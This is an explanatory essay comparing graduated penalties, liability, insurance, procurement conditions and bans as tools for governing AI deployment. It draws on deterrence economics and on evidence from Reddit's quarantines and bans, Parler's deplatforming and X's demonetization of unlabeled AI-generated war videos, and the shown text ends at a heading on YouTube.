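# Graduated Economic Sanctions and Outright Bans as Ways to Govern AI Deployment

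## How penalties, liability, insurance, purchasing rules and bans change behavior

Governments, online platforms, insurers and large customers influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence, and they have two broad ways to discourage conduct they regard as harmful. A graduated sanction is a financial penalty that rises as the conduct becomes more serious or frequent, but still allows the activity. (Here, "sanction" means a penalty on a firm or user, not a trade embargo between states.) An outright prohibition, or ban, forbids a whole activity, product or service and is enforced through blocking, fines or criminal penalties.

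Graduated sanctions and bans both apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to deployers, the people and organizations that put AI systems to use. Most of the theory for comparing the two methods predates AI. Economists developed it to study theft, pollution and accidents, and much of it carries over because it depends on gains, harms and the odds of getting caught, whatever the product.

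### Five levers

Fines are the most direct way to change behavior. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a lower maximum fine for giving regulators misleading information than for selling a prohibited type of system. Platforms can impose a similar penalty by demonetizing content or a service, which leaves it online but stops its provider from earning money from it. A video site may stop paying a channel that posts hundreds of AI-generated clips a week.

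Courts can also change behavior by ordering whoever caused harm to pay for it afterwards. In the United States, parents have sued chatbot companies for damages after the deaths of their children. No official fixes the amount in advance, but a company that expects to pay damages has to count them as a cost of the risky conduct. This effect is called liability pricing.

Insurance turns a possible large loss into a regular premium, and an insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover when a customer takes too little care. An insurance mandate makes cover for specified harms a legal condition of operating. California comes close to this by requiring companies that test driverless cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or an equivalent.

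A procurement condition is a requirement a supplier must meet to sell to a government or another large buyer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier that ignores such a condition loses the contract but breaks no law.

The last measure is the ban. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month.

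A ban differs in kind from penalties, liability, insurance and purchasing rules because it removes the lawful version of the activity, so anyone who still wants it has to break the rule or go elsewhere. But a ban still depends on someone detecting breaches and on offenders facing a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, treat a fixed limit on pollution as a tax that is zero up to the limit and prohibitively high beyond it. A ban is the same tax with the limit set at zero. In practice, the "prohibitively high" tax is the penalty the authorities can collect multiplied by the probability that they collect it. If the fine for breaking a ban is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, an offender can expect to pay only about $10 per violation on average.

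Authorities can strengthen a ban by enforcing it through a chokepoint, an intermediary that many operators depend on, such as an app store, payment processor, hosting provider or chip supplier. Watching a few intermediaries takes less work than watching thousands of operators, so authorities are more likely to detect violations.

### When a penalty deters

Most later work on deterrence starts from a condition that the economist Gary Becker wrote down in the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when its expected value to them exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. Let Y be the gain from the offense, f the money value of the punishment, p the probability of conviction, and U the satisfaction a person gets from a given sum. The expected value of the offense is then

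pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, satisfaction equals money, and the expression reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected sanction, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Leaving aside other uses of the offender's time, the offense is profitable only if the gain is larger than pf. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with one chance in ten of conviction, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100.

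Suppose a company could gain $10 million by releasing a product without the safety tests the law requires, and regulators would catch it 5% of the time. The penalty has to exceed $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million, for compliance to be the better choice financially. (If regulators also confiscate the gain whenever they catch the company, $190 million is enough.) But if everything the company owns is worth $50 million, nobody can collect more than that, so its expected sanction is at most 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, a quarter of what it stands to gain. Raising the statutory fine from $200 million to $2 billion would not change this company's incentives, but raising the chance of detection above 20% would.

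Becker noted that a fine costs society little because it only moves money from one party to another, whereas raising the chance of conviction takes investigators, lawyers and judges. If offenders cared only about the expected fine (the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the fine), the cheapest policy would be an enormous fine and almost no enforcement. One reason to doubt this policy is that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and estimates Becker cited for seven serious crimes in US states pointed that way. Judges and juries may also balk at convicting anyone when the punishment is huge. It is unclear how well evidence on street crime applies to AI companies. On Becker's analysis, a firm that dislikes risk would respond more to the size of the penalty.

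Stigler had a different objection to very heavy penalties, which is the main theoretical argument for grading them. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he has no reason to stop at $5 when he could take $5,000. The expected penalty therefore needs to rise with each increase in harm, and Stigler called the effect of that added penalty marginal deterrence. A rule that shut down any company for any breach of an AI regulation would lack marginal deterrence, because a firm that had already missed a reporting deadline would have nothing further to lose by hiding a dangerous fault. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, analyzed the case where an authority monitors all levels of an activity equally but can prosecute and punish them differently. They concluded that penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the authority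 should legalize some range of very minor acts.

The chance of being convicted at least once grows with each offense. At a 5% risk per offense, it reaches about 64% after 20 offenses. Stigler pointed out that the risk per offense also rises after each arrest, because the police learn the offender's habits. He treated sentencing as a statistical problem in which a first offense may be close to an accident, so a heavy penalty for it is mostly wasted, while a long record is good evidence of what the person will do next.

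*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. Above it come warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, license suspension and, at the top, license revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Persuasion works better when the firm knows that harsher penalties can follow. The regulator also needs the intermediate penalties, because a regulator that can only close a company will rarely do so over a modest violation, and the company knows this. The pyramid assumes that the regulator deals repeatedly with the same identifiable firm, which fits a frontier developer much better than an anonymous app maker who can reopen under a new name.

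### Firms that cannot pay, and Shavell's four tests

A party that cannot pay the damages it might cause, like the $50 million company above, is called judgment-proof, and liability deters it too little. Shavell (1986) observed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Suppose the company's product has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, but the company can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million and it will launch for any profit above that.

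A company that would pay for only part of the harm it causes will also take too little care. For example, a $3 million safety measure that halves the risk might save society $10 million in expected harm but save the company only $500,000 in expected liability, so the company skips it. Shavell found that the size of this problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. If the measure cost $800,000 and due care required it, the company would still skip it under strict liability, where it would save $500,000, but would adopt it under negligence, where it would avoid its full $1 million in expected liability.

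Such a company also will not choose to insure itself fully, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to bear without insurance. That share is 70% in Shavell's smaller example and 95% for the company with $50 million in assets and $1 billion of possible harm.

An insurance mandate can fix much of this if the insurer can check the company's precautions. A company that must buy full cover at a fair price pays a $20 million premium, so it launches only if the product is worth that much to it. If the insurer can check whether the company has adopted the $3 million measure, it cuts the premium by $10 million for doing so, and the company adopts it. The insurer then acts as something like a private regulator. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the company bears no loss from an accident, so in Shavell's model it takes no care at all.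 This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Here it makes the mandate worse for safety than having no insurance, because an uninsured company at least risks its own $50 million.

Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. Regulators can require a minimum level of assets, but that keeps out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm. For example, a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage even though the expected harm is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners willing to pay the $100,000. Courts can extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but they are expensive for the state.

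In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) set out four tests for choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and regulation beforehand. In *liability for accidents*, a dictionary entry on the economics of the subject, Shavell (2008) explained which option several of these tests favor.

| Test | Liability does better when | Regulation does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | private parties know more about the risk, and victims can see how harm came about | it takes official effort to find out who did what |
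| Ability to pay | the injurer's assets are close to the possible harm | the harm could far exceed the injurer's assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | victims can identify the injurer | the source of the harm is hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | accidents are rare, since courts act only after harm | lawsuits are frequent and expensive |

Courts can partly make up for injurers who escape liability by raising damages for those who do not. If injurers are held liable only a fraction q of the time, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. As with Becker's multiplier, the weakness is that a judgment-proof firm cannot pay, and at q = 5% damages would be 20 times the harm. Liability also has high administrative costs. By the estimates Shavell cited, the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

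How well liability suits AI depends on the company and the harm. A frontier developer knows its own models better than any agency does, which favors liability. But while it can pay for an ordinary injury, it perhaps can't pay for harm on the scale of an epidemic. And someone who uses a free tool to make a fake nude image of a classmate may be impossible to trace and sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators have incomplete information and injurers may not have to pay for all the harm they cause, and each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Economists have since built models of liability and taxes specifically for AI.

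### A price or a fixed limit

The theory so far explains how large a penalty must be, but not whether an authority should charge for harmful conduct or cap it. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the classic answer in the 1970s in *Prices vs. Quantities*, writing about problems such as pollution. He considered an authority that must choose a single price or a single quantity before it knows what compliance will cost. He framed the problem in terms of something desirable, such as clean air, so for AI the quantity is the amount of restraint or safety that a company supplies.

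Under a fixed quantity, the company supplies the same amount whatever it turns out to cost. Under a fixed price, it supplies less when costs come out high and more when they come out low. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

where:

- Δ is the expected net benefit under the best single price minus the expected net benefit under the best single quantity, so a positive Δ favors a price.
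- σ² is the variance of the cost shock, meaning the average squared error in the authority's estimate of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit).
- C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how quickly each extra unit gets more expensive. It is positive.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, or how quickly each extra unit loses value. It is negative.

The formula has two parts. If marginal cost is higher than expected by a, a company facing a price cuts its output by a/C″. This adjustment saves σ²/2C″ on average, which favors prices. But it also makes output vary, which reduces the expected benefit, especially when the benefit curve bends sharply. This second part is σ²B″/2(C″)², which is negative. Suppose σ² = 4 and C″ = 1. If the benefit curve is nearly straight, with B″ = −0.5, then Δ = 1 and the price is better. If it bends sharply, with B″ = −3, then Δ = −4 and the fixed quantity is better.

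A fixed limit works better than a price when damage rises steeply near a threshold. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming. A little less pollution at that point is worth a great deal, so an authority that sets a price and slightly misjudges the company's costs may leave the river unfit for swimming. Among AI harms, a charge per video would suit junk videos, because the thousandth probably does about the same small damage as the ten-thousandth. A fixed limit would suit step-by-step help in making a pathogen, because most of the damage may come with the first user who succeeds. The amount of such help should not depend on what filtering costs the company.

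Two further results bear on AI. The case for prices over limits is stronger when many independent producers supply the same thing, because those who can comply cheaply do more of the work. Limits become more attractive when a pass-or-fail check is much cheaper than continuous measurement. For example, it is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps out of an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

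Kaplow and Shavell think economists have drawn too much from Weitzman's result. They argue that it holds only because he restricts the authority to one flat tax rate. If the harm rises steeply, the tax can rise steeply too, and a company facing a schedule equal to the harm will choose the right level whatever its costs. In their analysis, uncertainty about the harm does not justify a fixed limit either, because the authority can charge the expected harm. Weitzman had conceded that there was no deep reason to consider only two simple signals, a flat rate and a fixed limit, but he defended them because more complicated ones are hard to write and understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already manage to read income tax tables, which are also schedules of varying rates.

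The dispute is partly administrative, but Kaplow and Shavell seem to have the stronger argument where one identifiable company causes a measurable harm.

 

When many companies jointly cause a harm, the right tax rate for each depends on what all the others do, and no company learns its rate until the authority has added up the total. Supporters of taxes and supporters of limits both assume that the authority can observe the conduct and collect the money, but an anonymous operator abroad escapes either one.

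### Two warnings from experience

The best-known evidence that a small penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

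Late arrivals at the six centers rose from an average of 8 a week per center before the fine to about 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four comparison centers, they fell from 10 to about 9 and then to about 8 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result by what parents learned from the fine. The contract had not specified the penalty for being late too often, and parents who feared something serious, perhaps losing their place, held back. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. Removing the fine did not restore their uncertainty. Another explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers and now felt they were buying a service. Guilt may matter little to an AI company, but a published schedule of small fines could still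 teach it that it faces no worse penalty.

The Haifa result does not hold for every fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examined the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centers in January 2013. Late pickups fell by close to 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden on staff. Because these measures came together, comparing the two years cannot show which of them reduced lateness, but a graduated penalty backed by a credible threat of exclusion is what Ayres and Braithwaite would have recommended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) presented the Haifa situation to online survey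 participants and found that a fine reduced the lateness they anticipated. This is weaker evidence because participants were predicting their behavior in a hypothetical scenario.

The second warning concerns bans. From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution prohibited making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Nobody kept sales records of the illegal trade, so in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how these figures moved with drinking in years with good sales data, then used that relationship to estimate drinking in the years without.

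"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed back to about 60–70% over the next several years. It barely changed just after repeal, then returned to its old level over the following decade. The estimates are rough because they are inferred from arrests and deaths. Police can change how readily they arrest drunks, and a switch from beer to bootleg spirits could raise deaths without raising consumption. Still, the estimates suggest that the ban had a large early effect, that much of it wore off as illegal supply grew, and that drinking remained well below its former level while the ban lasted. Data from only the first year or two would have overstated the lasting effect.

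### Four things to look for

Judging whether a sanction or a ban changed an AI company's conduct requires knowing, among other things, who the target was and what it stood to gain. A $10 million fine can be crushing or trivial depending on that gain and the company's assets. It also requires knowing exactly what the authority imposed, including how much, for how long, on whom, with what chance of detection, and whether a ban was enforced by blocking or existed only on paper.

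Judging a penalty's effect also requires measuring what changed against a comparison group. The Haifa daycare study had four centers without a fine, but few AI cases have a similar group, so a fall in violations after a penalty may have other causes.

Displacement means that a restricted activity moved to another provider, place or tool instead of stopping. Circumvention means that people kept using the restricted service by evading the restriction, for example through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anyone who counts activity only at the original site will mistake both for success.

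## Reddit's quarantines and bans

Reddit is a discussion website whose forums, called subreddits, are run by volunteer moderators. Since 2015 it has quarantined some hateful or violent subreddits, a graduated penalty, and banned others. Because the posts were public, researchers could compare what members did before and afterwards. This is about as close to a controlled comparison of the two methods as any platform offers, although Reddit did not choose the subreddits at random.

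Reddit's graduated penalty is the quarantine. A quarantined subreddit stays open, but it no longer appears in Reddit's search results or on its front page, and visitors must click past a content warning to enter. It also earns no advertising revenue, according to *Reddit quarantined*, a study of the policy. Moderators are unpaid, so Reddit loses that income, while the subreddit's members lose reach. Moderators can appeal, and The Daily Dot reported that they must explain in detail how they have changed how they run the forum. A ban makes the subreddit inaccessible and deletes its past posts, but its members keep their accounts and can post elsewhere on Reddit.

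The forum r/The_Donald went through every stage of Reddit's sanctions. Supporters of Donald Trump founded it in 2015, and it grew to about 790,000 subscribers. Reddit quarantined it in June 2019 over threats against police and public figures (Fortune, 2019). In February 2020 Reddit removed some of its moderators and stopped most members from posting. In late June 2020 Reddit banned it along with about 2,000 other subreddits, an event known as the Great Ban. This escalation is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

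Members of these forums made no money from them. They gained a place to meet and people who would read what they wrote.

### How many people took part

The main study of quarantines is *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020), led by the computer scientist Eshwar Chandrasekharan. It compared r/The_Donald and r/TheRedPill, a forum known for misogyny, with 100 control subreddits each. Quarantining cut the number of new users joining by 58% at r/The_Donald and by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill. Total posting fell by 52% at r/TheRedPill but hardly changed at r/The_Donald, where existing members kept posting.

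Bans also affected regular members of the banned forums. According to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), Reddit adopted a rule in 2015 against subreddits whose members used them to harass people while moderators did nothing. Under this rule, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to ridicule overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and a racist forum with over 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with similar users of related subreddits that stayed open, matched by account age, number of posts and votes received. After the ban, 21% of these r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Some members opened replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but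 Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks.

Researchers disagree about whether the Great Ban drove people off Reddit. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed about 16,500 regular members of the 15 most popular banned forums and found that 15.6% did not comment in the seven months after the ban. That study had no comparison group. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), the same team added a comparison group of about 17,000 users of three large general forums, and only about 2% of them left. But Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, used nearly every Reddit comment from 2020 and found that users of banned forums were no more likely to leave than other users.

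The two teams counted different people, which probably explains much of the gap. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included everyone who had left even one comment in a banned forum between January and March 2020, about 189,000 users, many of whom would not have missed it. Cima and colleagues included only people who had commented every month. The timing also matters because members of r/The_Donald had been moving to their own website since February, so some of those missing after June had probably left months earlier. The share who disappeared was 24% for r/The_Donald and 10% for r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest left-wing forum banned.

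Di Lizia and Shevchenko also found that the people who had depended most on the banned forums wrote 5–10% more comments on the rest of Reddit afterwards. Left-wing users accounted for the increase. To test whether the old groups had re-formed, the researchers measured how often former members replied to each other in other forums. The rate jumped in the week after the ban and then fell back.

Some communities left Reddit together. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, two weeks after quarantining it, and its members set up their own site. The researchers fitted trend lines to daily activity for the 120 days before and after each move and measured the break between them. For r/The_Donald,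 they used the date of the February 2020 posting restriction, which prompted the move.

Daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. In the r/The_Donald community, the number of daily posters fell by 65%, and the number of newcomers fell by 30% even though the quarantine had already reduced it.

Posts per user rose after the move, which could mean that moving had made people more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people who used the same name on r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 who did so for r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted about 43% less (The Donald) and 31% less (Incels) after moving. The average had risen because occasional posters did not move. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* also found lower activity among members of two other banned subreddits who moved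 to Voat, a rival site.

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right, with about 2.3 million daily users. On January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline until it found another host on February 25. Because Parler depended on Amazon's hosting, Amazon's decision shut down the whole platform, whereas Reddit's bans removed individual forums.

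In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing data that Nielsen collected from paid volunteers. They compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but hardly used Parler. After Parler's deplatforming, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 on phones, relative to the comparison group, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 on phones. Total use of fringe sites did not change by a statistically significant amount.

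The Parler case differs from the Reddit moves in three ways. The Nielsen data include people who only read or watch, whereas the Reddit studies count posts and comments. Parler's users could choose among established sites, while the Reddit communities had to start new ones. The shutdown also came at an exceptional political moment, so the same measure might work better at a calmer time.

### How those who stayed behaved

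Quarantines seem to do little to change how the remaining members talk. The study of r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald found no change in racist or misogynistic language. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), which covered both r/The_Donald's quarantine and its later posting restriction, found that activity and toxicity fell but members shared more politically extreme and less accurate news. The restriction was much harsher than the quarantine, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

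Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported that after the 2015 bans, members of the banned forums who stayed on Reddit cut their hate speech by at least 80%. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Before the ban, the share of words that came from a list of hateful terms was 0.40 percentage points higher for the racist forum's members than for matched users in the comparison group. Afterwards the gap was 0.08 points, a fall of 81%. On a longer list of words typical of the forum, the fall was 59%.

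These figures probably overstate how much people changed. The researchers built the word lists from the banned forums and counted everything members wrote on Reddit, including their posts in those forums. Closing a forum removes those posts even if members behave no differently elsewhere. Di Lizia and Shevchenko make this criticism and exclude the banned forums from their own analysis. Some of the evidence from 2015 avoids the problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,476 subreddits where former members at least doubled their posting, and found no significant rise in hate speech in them.

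Studies of the Great Ban that look only at the rest of Reddit find smaller improvements. Cima and colleagues used a machine-learning classifier to score comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average among members who stayed fell about 4%, from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group stayed almost flat. The first version of their study had no comparison group and put the fall at 6.6%. Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted slurs and found about 20% fewer. This reduction held when they compared people within the same discussion, so it did not come only from users moving to politer forums. Counting slurs is closer to measuring what Reddit had banned, since a toxicity classifier also reacts to ordinary swearing, but a slur count misses hateful comments in coded or polite language.

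A minority of users got worse, which the averages don't show. Cima and colleagues say that 5% of users increased their toxicity by more than 70%, meaning that their scores rose by over 0.1, or about 70% of the average user's score. Most of them did not post more than before, and other users did not reward them with more votes. The classifier's scores are noisy for people who comment rarely, but the pattern held among users who were consistently active.

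### How extreme those who left became

In 14 of the 15 forums that Cima and colleagues studied, users who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Their departure makes Reddit more pleasant whether or not they behave better elsewhere, and Reddit's own data cannot show what happened to them.

The r/The_Donald community became more extreme on its new site. Among posts that mentioned its favorite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share rated highly toxic rose by 42% right after the move. Among users matched by username across the two sites, toxic comments as a share of posts rose by about a third, so the increase was not only due to who chose to move. These users also wrote "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. The results held when the researchers left out the weeks after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. For r/Incels,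 the change in toxicity was not statistically significant.

r/The_Donald got smaller and more extreme. If posting fell by 55% and the toxic share of posts rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts would still fall by about 36%. That is a clear gain if the harm comes from the amount of abuse people read, but the overall change may be a loss if the harm comes from a few members who become violent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between toxic posts and real-world harm is still unclear.

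Evidence from other sites is mixed. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites a study in which users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. Cima and colleagues cite another in which politically polarized users who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a similar network, became less toxic, perhaps because they met fewer opponents to argue with. The destination's rules also matter. When Parler tightened its rules, its existing users became less toxic, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), although they shared more links to questionable sources.

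The r/The_Donald case also shows a drawback of escalating slowly. Reddit quarantined the forum eight months before it stopped members from posting, and in that time the moderators built a backup site and advertised it in posts pinned to the top of the forum. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest banning such communities earlier, before they have enough members to sustain a site of their own. But banning at the first breach gives moderators no chance to clean up, and will sometimes close forums that would have reformed.

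### Why this carries over only partly to AI

Quarantines and bans work on speech communities because speakers want an audience. A forum needs a steady supply of newcomers to replace people who drift away, and a quarantine cuts that supply. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that removing an individual influencer also reduces attention to them across the internet, not only on the platform that removed them.

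Someone who asks an AI tool for a fake nude image or for help with a scam does not need an audience, so the tool works just as well for them after it has lost 80% of its new users. Removing it from search results and recommendations would still reduce how many people find it, and a warning page might deter the curious, but neither would hinder a committed user much.

A private AI user can also switch more easily than members of r/The_Donald, who had to persuade one another to move to the same place and mostly never did. An AI user only has to find one other tool that is good enough. Parler is the closer comparison because its users had working alternatives and many of them only read or watched. A ban on one AI service is therefore likely to move a good deal of its use elsewhere unless the substitutes are much worse or face the same ban. People who run a freely downloadable model on their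 own computers do not need a host that someone could pressure.

The two cases are more alike when AI output needs viewers. A channel that posts AI-generated videos depends on recommendations as much as a subreddit does, and also on advertising income. Harassment with fake images often needs an audience too, since part of the harm comes from other people seeing them.

Private use is also harder to measure. The Reddit researchers could read what members wrote before and after a ban, and could sometimes follow them by username to another site. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders must rely on traffic figures, app downloads or surveys. They can use these to estimate how many people went elsewhere, but can learn little about whether the remaining users are doing something worse.

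## Cutting off payment for AI-generated videos and music

Many people who post AI-generated videos and songs want an audience mainly for the money it brings. A platform can remove this incentive by demonetizing them. Since 2025, X, YouTube and the French music service Deezer have each done some version of this, but they penalize different things and detect violations in very different ways.

### Who earns, and who would stop

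Video platforms and social networks pay creators largely for views and engagement. TikTok's program requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop", or cheap mass-produced AI content. On X, users with close to 100,000 followers can earn hundreds of dollars a month, according to Briefly's *X to ban users from earning revenue*. The software vendor OutlierKit estimated that 16 large AI channels that YouTube removed had together earned about $9.8 million a year, or roughly $600,000 each. The estimate is rough because outsiders can see a channel's views but not its payments.

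AI tools make it cheap to produce many clips. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce clips and hope that a few will go viral. Suppose a creator makes 300 clips a month for $1 each, and three go viral and earn $200 each. The creator makes a profit of $300 a month and could roughly double it by making twice as many clips. If the platform stops paying, the creator loses $300 a month and has a strong financial reason to quit.

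In Becker's terms, demonetization removes the gain from an offense, rather than adding a cost as a fine does. The platform keeps money it would have paid out, so the penalty works even on a creator who could not pay a fine.

People who don't post for money have much less to lose from demonetization. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identified accounts that appeared to support the Reform UK party and shared large amounts of AI-generated disinformation, and concluded that some of the partisan material probably came from teams working for the payouts. Demonetization could put those teams out of business but would hardly affect the real partisans.

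The penalty is also limited to the account's future earnings. An account that makes $300 a month loses $900 in a 90-day suspension. If the platform catches one fake in five, the expected penalty is $180 per fake, which is probably more than one extra video would bring in. But someone posting from a stolen or throwaway account has almost no future earnings to lose.

### X's rule on war videos

On March 3, 2026, days after the US and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a rule on AI-generated videos of armed conflict. Users who post such a video without disclosing that they made it with AI are suspended from X's revenue-sharing program for 90 days, and permanently after another violation (404 Media, 2026). X leaves the posts up and the accounts open. It finds violations through Community Notes (corrections written by volunteers) and through metadata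 or other signals from AI tools. Bier's announcement did not mention an appeal.

The penalty applies only to unlabeled AI-generated videos. A user who posts a fake missile strike but labels it as AI still gets paid. So does a user who presents video-game or old war footage as new, because AI didn't generate that footage.

The weak point of cutting off payment is detection. X displays a Community Note only when raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, a newsletter on digital deception, looked at notes about AI fakes of the Iran war during its first days. Eleven posts had a displayed note and over 36 million views. At least 38 others had a proposed note that X never displayed, and those had 47 million views. If X had acted on displayed notes alone, it would have caught about 22% of these posts and missed more than half the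 views. The real share was probably lower, since the sample leaves out fakes that nobody wrote a note about. Metadata could catch some of the rest, but posters can remove it.

There appears to be no before-and-after study of the rule. In mid-March, AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* reported that X had not responded when asked how many accounts it had demonetized. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that monitors extremism, told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. AFP's fact-checkers also kept finding fakes, many from accounts with the paid blue check mark that X requires for payouts. These are impressions from people who look for fakes professionally, so they cannot show whether the number of fakes rose or fell.

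ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) covers the war's first month, of which only the first three days came before the rule. It tracked two coordinated networks with a total of 41 accounts. Their posts drew more than 1.1 billion views, though many were not AI-generated. Unlabeled AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed US jets received millions of views. An AI video of an attack on Tel Aviv received more than 11 million even though it was labeled.

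X removed many of these accounts, but new ones joined the networks while ISD was watching. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) quotes Bier on a similar case, in which one man in Pakistan was running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. Their usernames had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. A 90-day suspension does little to stop someone who can steal another account.

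ISD could not tell whether the two networks were after money or influence, which limits what the remaining fakes can show about the rule. It may have failed to deter people who post for pay. Or many of them may have stopped, leaving mostly fakes from partisans and from the many users who, as AFP noted, were never in the revenue program. X, which alone has the payment records, could find out by comparing paid and unpaid accounts that posted AI war videos before and after March 3, much as the Reddit researchers compared members of banned forums with similar users.

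In August 2026 X announced that it was replacing its whole revenue-sharing program with Original Content Rewards. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* lists the entry conditions, which include a paid subscription, at least 500 verified followers and 5 million organic impressions in the past three months. Creators must also verify their identity to get paid. X gives rejected applicants one appeal and lets them apply again after 90 days. According to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, users whose pay X has paused for a violation cannot enroll for the time being. X attributed the change to creators earning money from other people's material, not to AI fakes. But the stricter conditions may strengthen the war-video penalty, because a replacement account now takes longer to start earning.

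### YouTube's rules on mass-produced videos

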